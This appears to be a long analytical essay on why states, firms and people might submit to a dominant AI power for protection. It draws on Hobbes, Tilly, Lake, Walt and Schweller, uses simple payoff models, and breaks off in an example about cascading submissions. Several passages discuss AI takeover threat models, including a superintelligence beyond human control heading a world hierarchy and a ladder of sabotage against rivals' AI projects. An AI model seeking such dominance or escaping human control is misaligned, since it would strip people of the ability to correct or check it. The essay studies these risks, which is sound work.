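# Incentives to submit to a dominant AI power in exchange for protection

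## What it means to submit to a dominant AI power for protection

A weaker party submits for protection when it accepts a stronger party's authority over matters it used to decide for itself, in exchange for security. Villagers have made this exchange with local lords, and small states have made it with empires. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could revive it on a much larger scale, because one state, company, leader or AI system may gain means of attack and defence that nobody else can match.

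Events of June 2026 show how such a bargain could arise. The American developer Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a limited version of a stronger model, Mythos 5, which it offered to only a small group of users because it was good at finding the software flaws that hackers exploit. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the United States Department of Commerce then ordered the company to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost them without warning. According to *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026), more than 100 cybersecurity experts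 protested, arguing that Mythos was not uniquely good at finding flaws and that taking away strong defensive tools could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them.

Suppose one of those allied governments had come to depend on such a model to defend its power grid, and Washington offered lasting access if American officials could decide which other AI systems the country bought. A government that accepted would be safer from hackers but would give up control over those purchases.

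### How a lead in AI could turn into dominance

Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed top human experts in the fields that decide who holds power, such as research, cyber operations, weapons design and strategy. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be far more capable than any human in almost every kind of thinking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might stand as far above people as people stand above frogs or fieldmice. No such system exists. The most capable AI models at a given time are called frontier models, and Mythos 5 was one of these in June 2026.

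A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could overpower all rivals together. Writers differ on whether the lead also has to last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how a leading state might reassure others, requires that the holder get its way across every lever of power and be able to keep that position indefinitely. The difference matters to a weaker party, which can hope to wait out a two-year lead but not a permanent one. "Dominant AI power" is a looser term than either definition, covering any state, company, group, person or AI system whose control of advanced AI gives it power that no one else can match, or makes others expect that it will.

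*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that somebody could reach this position, which it calls the dominance doctrine. In this argument, AI systems first take over most AI research, so the supply of human researchers no longer limits the pace. Better systems then do better research, and whoever started first extends its lead. The leader next applies its systems to industry and weapons, including automated factories, drone swarms, missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence, and cyber attacks that disable an enemy's ability to strike back. It can then stop every other AI programme, by threat or by force, and its position becomes permanent.

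The argument depends mostly on the claim that the leader pulls away. For that to happen, progress itself must speed up, and the follower must fail to copy, steal or buy its way level in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that two developers' systems double in capability every four months, on whatever measure one likes, and that one developer is six months behind. The leader is then 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as capable, and it will still be 2.8 times as capable ten years later, because steady exponential growth keeps the ratio fixed. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same six-month delay makes the leader 2^6, or 64, times as capable.

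In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the fullest case for expecting technological progress to speed up. They estimate that the computing power behind notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, and that improvements made after training add another factor of roughly three. Together these come to more than thirtyfold a year, while the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent. Once AI systems do about as much research as humans, the total should start to grow at close to the AI rate, and they think a century of technological progress in a decade is then likely. Some of the inputs are informal company estimates, and more research effort does not produce proportionally more results. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a smaller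 boost in fields that need slow or costly experiments, such as drug development.

Human deliberation would not speed up along with the technology. In one thought experiment, it would be as if the last hundred years of inventions had arrived on schedule while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A cabinet could have to decide whether to place its country under a protector with similarly little time to think.

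Experts dispute nearly every step. Amadori and colleagues find two rival schools. One accepts the dominance doctrine's view of how fast AI will advance but expects humans to lose control of ASI, so that no human power wins. The other expects AI to automate a great deal of work without ever giving one actor the means to prevail over all the rest. Rendall and colleagues collect more specific objections. One is that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even ASI would struggle to overcome, and other analysts think espionage would make any lead short-lived. Forecasts do not settle much either. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, respondents gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. But 80,000 Hours points out in *Extreme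 power concentration*, a problem profile for people choosing careers, that respondents to the same survey gave even odds that all human occupations would be automated only by 2116. The 69-year gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that the respondents had no firm view. Estimates have also come down quickly since then.

The evidence from 2026 shows real leads but no dominance. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found in March that the best public model completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack on a company as the best one eighteen months earlier, at about £65 an attempt. In July, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. It got through a 32-step simulated corporate network once in ten tries, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven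 times in ten. On a harder test of 41 recent flaws in one piece of software, Kimi K3 never gained full control over what the program runs, the most severe outcome, while the most capable closed models did so about twenty times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare raw ability. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that the gap is real but narrowing.

Control of the inputs is more lopsided than the models are. Two countries, the United States and China, hold about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier systems. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, add that Nvidia took 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors. Dominance has not arrived, but a government could still reasonably plan for it.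 *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that the prospect may increasingly worry foreign security officials even while its technical possibility remains deeply uncertain. They fear what the paper calls "trampling", the use of a decisive advantage to undermine a country's survival. That fear can push a state towards a protector years before anyone knows whether such an advantage is possible.

### Protectors, clients and what changes hands

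In this exchange, a protector offers security and a client gives up some control over its own decisions to get it. The obvious protector is a state that hosts the leading AI developers, but it could also be a company that rations access to its best model, or a leader who personally commands the AI systems that run an army. It could even be an AI system acting for itself. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could turn international relations from anarchy into hierarchy, and that an artificial superintelligence beyond human control might itself take the top place in that hierarchy.

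Clients can be states, firms, officials or ordinary citizens, and one party can be both a client and a protector. In June 2026, foreign customers depended on Anthropic for their defences, while Anthropic carried out an order from its own government it considered unwarranted.

Three conditions define submission for protection:

1. The client faces a serious threat.
2. The protector can reduce that threat.
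3. The client gives up control over some of its own decisions.

Control has passed to the protector when its decision on a question stands even though the client would have decided differently. Paying the protector or taking its advice is not enough. The transfer can cover a single subject, such as which chips a country may import, or almost everything. The client does not have to like the arrangement or think it fair.

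An alliance of near equals lacks the control that submission involves. Each member protects the other and accepts some limits, but neither can simply tell the other what to do. Buying a service also lacks this control, though the distinction takes more care to draw because a customer can depend heavily on a supplier without obeying it.

A bank that relies on a foreign AI model to find flaws in its software faces a real threat, and the model reduces it. Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026, and officials from the United States, Canada and Britain met leading bankers to discuss the danger, as iTnews reported in *AI-boosted hacks with Anthropic’s Mythos could have dire consequences for banks*. Banks run decades-old programs alongside new ones, and many use the same vendors, so one flaw can expose many banks. A handful of large American banks had access to the model by May.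 *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (Reuters, 2026) quotes one person familiar with the findings as saying that the tool was uncovering several hundred to thousands of low- and moderate-risk weaknesses. Banks were patching some flaws in days that might previously have waited weeks.

Those banks gave only money in return, paying $25 for every million tokens (fragments of text) they fed into the model and $125 for every million it produced. A foreign bank on the same terms would still choose which flaws to fix, whom to lend to and which other tools to buy. It would be a customer, however much it would suffer if the supply stopped. It would become a client, under the definition used here, once the supplier or the government with power over the supplier made access depend on how the bank decided some other matter. The means to impose such a condition already exist.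 Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to frontier models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, without notice and regardless of alliances.

### Hobbes on surrender and the limits of obedience

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the oldest full analysis of exchanging submission for protection in *Leviathan* (1651). Chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, compares two ways in which people come under a ruler. They may set one up because they fear each other, or they may "subject themselves to him they are afraid of", as a conquered people does. Hobbes argues that the second kind of subject is just as bound to obey as the first, because both submit out of fear. If promises made from fear of death were void, he reasons, nobody in any state would owe obedience.

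Hobbes also distinguishes submission from surrender. A conqueror gains a right over the vanquished man not by victory alone, but only when the man agrees to serve for as long as he is left his life and the liberty of his body. A prisoner in chains has made no such agreement, so Hobbes allows him to break out and even to kill his captor. When a soldier throws down his arms and begs for quarter, the victor has promised nothing either, and may still decide to kill him after further thought. Submission for protection differs from this kind of surrender because it has terms on both sides, even if they are bad ones.

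Under Hobbes's terms, the master may use the servant's goods, labour and children as often as he sees fit, and the servant cannot complain of injury because he has authorised in advance whatever the master does. An allied government that lets Washington choose its AI suppliers gives up far less. Hobbes also limits the bargain in chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*. Nobody can sign away the right to defend his own body, and the subject's duty to obey lasts only while the ruler can protect him: "The end of obedience is protection", where "end" means purpose. When the ruler's power fails, the subject may seek protection from another ruler.

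The freedom to leave a protector that can no longer defend its client is useful in a world of several powers whose fortunes rise and fall. It is of very little use against the holder of a decisive strategic advantage, because that protector's power does not fail and the client has no other power to turn to. The clause also covers only a protector's loss of ability, so it does not help a client whose protector can still defend it but later finds that it would gain more by breaking its promise.

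Hobbes saw how hard it is to restrain such a power but, unlike most modern readers, concluded that people should accept unlimited rule. He argues in *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical* that anyone who wants to limit a sovereign must submit to a greater power that can limit it, and so ends up with a more powerful sovereign. He thought unlimited rule was bad but perpetual war was much worse. His argument leaves out the possibility that several powers, none of them supreme, might check one another. That omission matters a great deal for AI, where the alternative to a single protector may be rivalry among a few developers and states rather than a war of all against all.

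### When the protector is the danger

In submission for protection, the threat must be one that would remain if the protector vanished. Otherwise, the arrangement is a protection racket. For example, a shop owner who pays the mafia appears to meet all three conditions, since the owner faces a threat of broken windows, the mafia can lift it, and the owner loses control over certain decisions, such as whether to call the police. But this is a racket, because the threat would disappear if the mafia did.

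This test follows the American sociologist Charles Tilly's *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985). For Tilly, a racketeer creates a danger and charges for protection against it. A legitimate protector provides protection that people need but has little control over whether the danger appears, and is more clearly legitimate if its price is no higher than its competitors'. Tilly argued that many governments have invented or provoked the foreign threats they defended their citizens against, or have themselves been the largest threat to their citizens' livelihoods, and that to this extent they ran rackets. He acknowledged that his essay offered an analogy with few illustrations and little evidence, but the distinction has held up well as a way to sort cases.

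Most real protectors both extort and protect. A gang that extorts money from a shop may also keep worse gangs off the street. Tilly separates the two with an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane. Suppose a prince can hold off foreign enemies and keep his subjects in line for 50 million pounds, but collects 75 million in taxes to do it. The extra 25 million is tribute, the profit he makes because he has no competitor. Suppose also that one of his merchants pays 10 pounds of those taxes and gets safe access to world markets, while foreign merchants pay their own princes 15 pounds for the same thing. The merchant is 5 pounds better off than his rivals, and Lane calls this his protection rent. So an efficient protector can overcharge its clients and still be attractive, because they do better than the clients of a less efficient one.

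How much tribute a protector takes depends on who owns it. Lane expected a government that citizens really controlled to keep both costs and tribute low. A self-interested monarch would take as much tribute as possible, and officials who owned the government would also pay themselves well. Lane also thought that the production of force tends towards monopoly, because force is cheaper to produce on a large scale and competition raises everyone's costs. If advanced AI also tends towards monopoly, clients lose Tilly's easiest way to check whether a price is fair, which was to compare it with what competitors charge.

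Some companies build models skilled at hacking and then sell those models for defence. The case for calling this a racket on Tilly's definition is weak for now, because no single developer decides whether such tools exist. Kimi K3 came from a different company in a different country, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations in the July tests. A more plausible complaint is that developers exaggerate the threat. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some developers' warnings about their own models serve partly as marketing, and Tilly also counted protection against imaginary threats as a racket. If one developer gained a very long lead, the only attacks its clients still had reason to fear might be attacks by its own systems. Its offer of protection would then have become a racket, even if the contract had not changed.

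### Authority between states comes in degrees

The political scientist David Lake applied the idea of an exchange to relations among modern states. Lake (2009), in *Regional hierarchy*, accepts his field's usual view that the world as a whole is in anarchy, meaning there is no authority above states, but denies that this holds for particular pairs of states. In these pairs, a dominant state provides order, including security against violence, and a subordinate state complies with its commands and treats them as rightful. Lake measures the depth of a hierarchy by how many actions the dominant state may command. If it may command actions 1 to 5 and no others, the hierarchy is partial, and the hierarchy deepens if its authority extends to actions 6, 7 and 8. The scale runs from full sovereignty to spheres of influence, whose members may not ally with other great powers, then to protectorates,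 where the dominant state regulates broad areas of security policy, and finally to empires.

Lake ties authority to legitimacy. Submission for protection is broader, since it also covers a client that obeys reluctantly. Lake's counting rule still applies unchanged, and it is the best way to measure how much a client has given up.

A member of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) that has no nuclear weapons of its own has submitted to the United States on one extremely important subject and kept its freedom on most others. Russia's arsenal threatens it, and the American promise of nuclear retaliation reduces that threat. By relying on this promise instead of building its own weapons, the member has let an American president decide whether anyone will fire a nuclear weapon in its defence. It still sets its own taxes, elects its own government and can refuse to follow the United States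 into a war elsewhere. France has its own arsenal and leaves much less for the United States to decide, so for France the treaty is closer to an alliance of equals.

Statistical evidence suggests that states treat such arrangements as a trade. In "Escape from the State of Nature", a 2007 study of many countries, Lake found that states in hierarchical relationships spend a significantly smaller share of national income on defence than states outside them. His later work reports that subordinate states are more open to trade, especially with other subordinates of the same power, and that the dominant state is more likely to aid them in a crisis. He also reports that subordinates are more likely to follow the dominant state into wars, often with little more than a declaration, as most of Latin America followed the United States into both world wars.

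These findings fit the idea that states give up some sovereignty in exchange for protection, but they do not prove it. A country in a quiet region might spend little on its army and host a friendly power's troops without either fact explaining the other. An ordinary ally that lets its partner pay for defence would also spend less. The findings also depend heavily on how hierarchy is measured. G. John Ikenberry's review of Lake's book *Hierarchy in International Relations* lists American military bases, exchange-rate links and trade dependence among the indicators, and a state can have all three while giving up few decisions. Any attempt to count an AI power's clients by their data centres or model contracts would have the same problem because, as with the bank, it is much easier to observe whether a country is dependent than whether it obeys.

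### The fear of concentrated power

Writers on AI worry that this could end in power concentration, the gathering of political, economic and military control in so few hands that others cannot check it. Stead and Hobbs call it "extreme" only when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire the power, they use it to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it.

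The last feature sets the AI case apart from older tyrannies. The European rulers Tilly describes conceded protection, and limits on their own conduct, because the people they exploited resisted and because for centuries they needed their lords' troops to fight wars. Stead and Hobbs point out that ordinary people have held a stake in their societies through their labour, spending, military service and the need for their cooperation in government. Automation could remove each of these, which would leave a client who submits with no leverage to renegotiate. 80,000 Hours infers that strikes and uprisings would lose their force, and adds that AI systems might carry a dictator's values forward after the dictator's death.

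The profile describes three routes to such an outcome. A small group could use AI to seize existing institutions, for instance in a coup with automated forces. An AI developer or a country could become so rich that institutions no longer constrained it. Or people could lose the ability to see what was happening, because the AI advisers they relied on were biased towards the companies that built them. The profile's invented scenario combines all three. A firm called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The US government, afraid that China will overtake it, merges American AI development under a secret council and gives Apex three of the nine seats. When the president later tries to block an Apex merger that would give the combined company 60 per cent of American AI computing power, the council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory, and the attempt fails. By 2035 the executives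 could take over openly but have no need to. At each stage officials give up a decision because they fear something worse, not because anyone has conquered them.

80,000 Hours considers this future uncertain and sees some benefits in it. AI may turn out less powerful than expected, the leader's gains may taper off, and regulators may cope. A sole developer would have less reason to cut corners on safety, and there would be no danger of war between great powers if one country held all the power. 80,000 Hours calls several of the routes it describes to this future speculative, but still ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world.

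It finds some hope in the fact that almost everyone, including most of today's powerful people, has an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power. The incentive to seek protection weakens that hope. A state, a general or a company may sincerely prefer a world without a dominant AI power and still conclude, once one is rising, that accepting its protection is the safest choice. International relations scholars call this bandwagoning, which means joining the strongest or most threatening party. Even when the others share an interest in stopping the strongest party, each can still make a separate deal with it.

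## When weaker parties join the strongest and when they combine against it

Scholars have long disagreed about how often states bandwagon, or join the strongest or most threatening power. If most states instead balance, by arming or allying against that power, a bid for dominance creates its own opposition, but if most bandwagon, each success makes the next one easier. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, observes that scholars have traditionally expected states to balance, while policymakers have tended to expect them to bandwagon. In 1947 the American official Dean Acheson warned the US cabinet that if Greece came under Russian control, the effects would spread to Turkey, Italy, France and the rest of Western Europe. Napoleon expected a similar effect in 1794, when he said that Spain and Italy would fall by themselves once France had overwhelmed Germany.

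### Power, threat and profit

Kenneth Waltz set out the modern case for balancing in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that states put security first because no government stands above them, and so they join the weaker of two coalitions. A state that wanted as much power as possible would join the stronger one, but Waltz thought states care more about keeping their existing position. Stephen Walt's *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985) argued that a state allied with the dominant power has to trust in "its continued benevolence", so it is safer with partners that cannot easily dominate it.

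Two years later, in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Walt argued that states balance against threats, and that power is only one part of a threat. A strong state is more threatening if it is nearby, if its forces are good at attacking, and if others think its aims are aggressive. Waltz's rule predicts that other states would have joined the Soviet side during the Cold War, because the United States and its allies were considerably stronger. Walt's theory explains why they did not. On his theory, other governments would respond to an AI leader's apparent intentions as well as to the quality of its models. Distance would probably protect them less than it did states in the past, because a cyber attack can cross an ocean as easily as a border.

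Walt defined bandwagoning as aligning with the source of danger. His description of it in a later essay is very close to submission for protection, since the vulnerable state enters an unequal exchange in which it makes concessions, accepts a subordinate role and tolerates illegitimate acts by its new ally.

Schweller objects that this definition covers only states that give in. Many states have joined the stronger side for gain. Italy declared war on France in 1940 mainly to share in Germany's victory, and Stalin entered the war against Japan in 1945 for spoils that others had mostly earned. A state can also join the likely winner without finding either side more dangerous. Early in the War of the Spanish Succession, Italians who had little love for either the French or the Austrian dynasty went over to Austria after its army beat the French at Chiari. Schweller argues that states balance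 to avoid losing what they have and usually bandwagon to gain what they want.

Either fear or the hope of gain could draw a government towards an AI leader. One government might fear hackers that only the leader's models can stop, while another might want cheap computing power and faster growth. Strictly speaking, only the first is submitting for protection, but both governments' votes and chip purchases would help the leader equally.

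### What the historical record shows

Walt tested his theory on the alliances Middle Eastern states made between 1955 and 1979. He found that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning. Threats mattered more than shared ideology, and neither foreign aid nor political penetration was a powerful cause of alignment by itself. States were more likely to bandwagon if they were weak, if they had no credible allies, or if one side had nearly won a war.

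Schweller points out that every state in Walt's sample faced an external threat throughout the period, so the study could not have found unthreatened states joining for gain. Other critics think Walt overlooked domestic threats. Deborah Larson argues that a weak regime may join a hostile great power because doing so ends foreign subversion, undermines domestic rivals and brings in money. Walt's supporters can answer that such a regime is still balancing against its most dangerous enemy, which is domestic. A more serious limit for the AI case is that Walt studied a period with two superpowers, when a government that feared one could usually seek help from the other. A decisive strategic advantage would remove that choice.

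Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined five centuries of alliances and found that European states often formed coalitions against the strongest land power on their continent, but much less often against the leading sea power. As power in the global maritime system became more concentrated, coalitions against its leader became fewer and smaller, and states allied with the leader more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory.

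An AI leader could look like either kind of power. If it mainly sells models and computing time, other countries may align with it, as they did with the leading naval powers. If it can disable their armed forces, it threatens their survival as a conquering neighbour would. One company or state could move from the first role to the second in a short time, with much the same technology, so countries that saw it as a trading partner might not start to balance against it until doing so had become very hard.

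This record does not support a general law that states balance against the strongest power. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon concludes that a "weak" version of balance-of-power theory might be salvaged, but that scholars would do better to treat balancing as something to explain. A more useful question is what would make a particular party join the strongest or combine with others against it.

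### The condition for joining

A weaker party usually has to choose before it knows whether the leader will win. Its outcome depends on its choice and on whether the leader wins, which has probability q. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better for the party.

| | Leader prevails | Leader fails |
|---|---|---|
| Party joined | a = 40 | c = 50 |
| Party resisted | b = 0 | d = 80 |

On average, joining is worth qa + (1 − q)c and resisting is worth qb + (1 − q)d. Joining is better when

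q(a − b) > (1 − q)(d − c).

The left side is what the party gains from having joined if the leader wins, multiplied by the chance of that happening. The right side is what it loses from having joined if the leader fails, again multiplied by the chance. If a is larger than b and d is larger than c, the condition becomes

q > (d − c) / ((a − b) + (d − c)).

With the numbers in the table, the threshold is 30/70, or about 43 per cent. At even odds, joining is worth 45 and resisting is worth 40, so the party joins.

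Yet this party would be better off if the leader failed. If it joins, it gets 50 when the leader fails and only 40 when the leader succeeds. Its best result, 80, comes from resisting a leader that fails. A government's decision to join therefore doesn't show that it wants the leader to win. If enough parties reason this way, a leader could win with the help of supporters who all hoped it would lose.

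The same formula shows where Walt and Schweller differ. Walt worries about trusting a dominant power. If the party expects the leader to keep its promises only half the time and to leave it with nothing otherwise, a falls from 40 to 20 and the threshold rises to 60 per cent. If the leader instead offers the party a large share of the winnings, a rises to 90 and the threshold drops to 25 per cent. The party will then back even a leader that will probably lose, as Schweller's opportunists might. The leader can also lower the threshold by punishing resisters, and the opposing coalition can raise it by punishing those who join.

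So far q has been the same whatever the party does, which is reasonable for a small country but wrong for a large one. Suppose the leader has a 60 per cent chance of prevailing with a large country's help and a 40 per cent chance without it. With the payoffs in the table, joining is worth 44 and resisting is worth 48, so the large country resists. A small country that faces even odds and the same payoffs joins. This fits Walt's finding that strong states balance more reliably than weak ones, without assuming that strong states are braver.

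### What advanced AI changes

Balancing takes time, because governments have to notice a danger, agree about it and then arm. Robert Kaufman argues that the democracies of the 1930s balanced slowly even though Hitler had given ample warning. Walt replied that Hitler's aims were unclear before the Munich agreement of 1938, and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. Even on Walt's reading, that vigorous response came six years after Hitler took power. An AI leader whose progress was speeding up might get out of reach in much less time. A party that waited for others to organise could find that q had already passed its threshold.

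Governments will also find it hard to estimate q. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, and that available tests are imprecise and often wrong. Governments with the same interests may therefore choose opposite sides because they read the evidence differently. A country could even enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy was already inside its networks. The leader's own statements would not help much, because it could have reason to exaggerate its chances to attract clients or to play them down to avoid an attack on its data centres.

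AI may change the value of a late ally more than anything else. In many past contests, a state that could tip the balance gave its support to whichever side offered the most. A middle power (a state with real economic or military weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI) can still do this while the leader needs its chips, electricity or engineers. If AI systems later take over research and production, the leader may need little from anyone. If a late joiner can expect only 5 from a victorious leader, and the other payoffs are unchanged, the chance of a leader's victory at which joining becomes better than resisting rises to about 86 per cent. But if the leader is already 95 per cent certain to win, joining is still worth 7.25 and resisting only 4, so the country would be right to submit even though it would get almost nothing in return. Governments that foresee this have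 a reason to make their deals early, when they know least about who will win.

Nuclear weapons have the opposite effect, because they may protect a country that resists even when the leader prevails elsewhere. If b rises from 0 to 30 in the original example, the threshold rises from 43 to 75 per cent. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks this protection will last because states can hide nuclear weapons more easily than enemies can find them, and launch them more easily than enemies can stop them. A single warhead that gets through could do intolerable damage, so he finds it almost impossible to imagine a rational government attempting a disarming strike.

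Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are less confident in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They distinguish two levels of advantage. The smaller lets a state subdue its adversaries but leaves nuclear deterrence intact, while a "strategic monopoly" overturns deterrence as well. AI-designed cyber weapons or drones might be enough for the smaller advantage. A monopoly would need, for example, sensors that reveal every submarine, a way to locate every mobile launcher, or a missile defence that stops whatever survives a first strike. If the leader had only the smaller advantage, nuclear states could refuse to obey it, but most other countries could not. Since most countries have no nuclear weapons, the leader could still gain many clients.

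Weisiger doubts that even the smaller advantage would be easy to use. In Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with jamming and simple nets. No reliable method lets software cross an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. The United States had plenty of military power in Iraq and Afghanistan but could not impose the governments it wanted. These are good reasons to doubt quick victories, but the adversaries in his examples could adapt about as fast as the attacker innovated. If one side's AI systems produced ten new weapons in the time its opponent took to counter one, the Ukrainian pattern might not hold. His evidence about hiding warheads is harder to dismiss, because hiding them depends less on keeping up with the attacker's innovations.

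### Could rivals sabotage the leader?

A state that can't match the leader and won't join it may try to stop it from winning. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that the threat of such sabotage already restrains the superpowers, a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They consider a state watching a rival race towards ASI. The rival might lose control of its system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control, in which case it could dominate everyone else. Either outcome threatens the watching state's survival, so it has a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds. Because each state can foresee this reaction, none dares to try for a monopoly.

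The attacks would form a ladder:

1. Spies learn what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training of a model, much as the Stuxnet computer worm was meant to damage Iran's nuclear programme without revealing who was responsible.
3. Open cyber attacks hit the cooling or power supply of data centres.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centres themselves.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

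Defending against all this would be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and would push the cost of the whole project into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The data centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They want governments to keep the standoff stable by agreeing on what each step of the ladder means, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. If they are right, q stays low for any single leader, and weaker states have much less reason to submit to one.

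Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He gives each a probability that assumes the earlier claims are true:

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects an American monopoly on ASI to leave it almost powerless | about 70% |
| China then carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
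| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

These multiply to roughly 25 per cent. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show that an argument can be plausible at every step and still probably fail.

China might misjudge the danger, since influential people there seem more sceptical than Americans that today's methods will lead to ASI. It might also expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models, and so see no need to attack. There is also no clear red line. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but a developer can enlarge its data centres gradually, without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. Nobody has said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired.

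Fear of escalation seems the most serious obstacle to attacking the leader in AI. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's ostensibly harmless research. But they say either might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative was a rival with a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be especially likely once AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. By then, however, the leader might already be able to withstand an attack.

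Most middle powers could not use this strategy. A country without nuclear weapons that bombed an American or Chinese data centre would invite retaliation it might not survive. It could instead quietly help a superpower carry out sabotage, or hope that another country took the risk. Even a successful standoff would still leave two much stronger states, each able to offer it protection on its own terms.

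Sabotage and submission both depend on fear of dominance. If leaders came to share Weisiger's view that the first country to build very capable AI would gain only a limited advantage, they would have little reason to attack a rival's data centres or to submit to that rival.

### Neutrality and hedging

Many governments would rather avoid the choice by hedging, which means keeping ties with rival powers so as not to depend on one. Suppose that hedging in the earlier example gives a country 25 if the leader prevails and 70 if it fails. Hedging is then better than both resisting and joining when q is between about 29 and 57 per cent. It suits a country that is unsure who will prevail, because it does moderately well either way.

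Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, studied how South Korea, Singapore and India have dealt with the contest between the United States and China. South Korea has mainly delayed. One projection for 2025 put its share of the world's memory chip production at more than 60 per cent. It is an American ally, but more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024. When Washington restricted chip and equipment sales to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023, Seoul obtained exemptions that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories with American equipment. The exemptions gave the companies time to rearrange investments worth billions of dollars.

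Singapore has chosen partners project by project, working with the United States, China and the European Union. Tran argues that this is easier for Singapore than for South Korea because Singapore's strengths are in data, cybersecurity and technical standards, which are easier to redirect than a chip factory. India used its leadership of the G20 group of major economies in 2023 to move discussion of AI away from security and towards development and inclusion, while continuing to work with Washington on technology.

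These cases show that countries between the superpowers have some room to bargain, but they can lose it quickly. In mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke South Korea's exemptions. Washington also scrapped a scheme for rationing advanced chips in which Seoul had secured a place among the most trusted countries. Singapore's position as a neutral hub rests partly on data centres run by three American companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Tran calls the study an initial exploration and does not claim that the three governments consciously planned these strategies. The study deals mostly with trade and influence over rules, so it is not evidence that a hedging country would be safe from attack. Each of the three countries could bargain because two large powers wanted its cooperation.

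How long a middle power can avoid choosing a patron depends partly on what the superpowers do with their best models. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) describes a world in which both superpowers treat AI mainly as something to sell, so a middle power with a reliable source of income can buy from either and play one off against the other. If both restrict their models for military reasons, the middle power has to choose a patron, make itself indispensable and prove that it can guard secrets. The hardest case is when the United States restricts its models to protect its lead while China offers cheaper ones to almost everyone. A country that chose the Chinese models would save money, but it could be badly exposed if the American ones later became essential to its security.

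By the summer of 2026, the situation had moved somewhat closer to the mixed case. The US government had ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before serving foreigners, and anyone could download the Chinese model Kimi K3. Such restrictions can make hedging pointless. Suppose the leader treats hedgers almost as badly as resisters, so that a hedger gets 5 instead of 25 when the leader prevails. Hedging then beats joining only if q is below about 36 per cent, and beats resisting only if q is above about 67 per cent. No value of q meets both conditions, so the country always does better by picking a side.

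## How each submission makes the next more likely

Each government that joins an AI leader gives the remaining governments a stronger reason to join, and a run of such decisions is called a cascade. The new member brings chips, money or engineers that improve the leader's chance of winning. It also leaves the holdouts with one fewer possible ally, and gives them reason to think that another government, perhaps with better intelligence, expects the leader to win.

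Governments can easily overestimate how much evidence earlier submissions provide. After nine governments have joined, the tenth may think that nine intelligence services separately judged the leader likely to win, when eight of the nine just followed the first. The leader may soon become as strong as the tenth government mistakenly believed it was, because its nine new clients add to its strength.

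### Ten states and one leader

As an example with invented numbers, suppose ten states are deciding whether to join an AI leader. Each joins once the leader's chance of winning reaches that state's threshold. The thresholds run from 40 per cent for the most willing state to 85 per cent for the most reluctant, in steps of 5 percentage points. The leader starts with a 40 per cent chance of winning and gains 5 percentage points from each state that joins.

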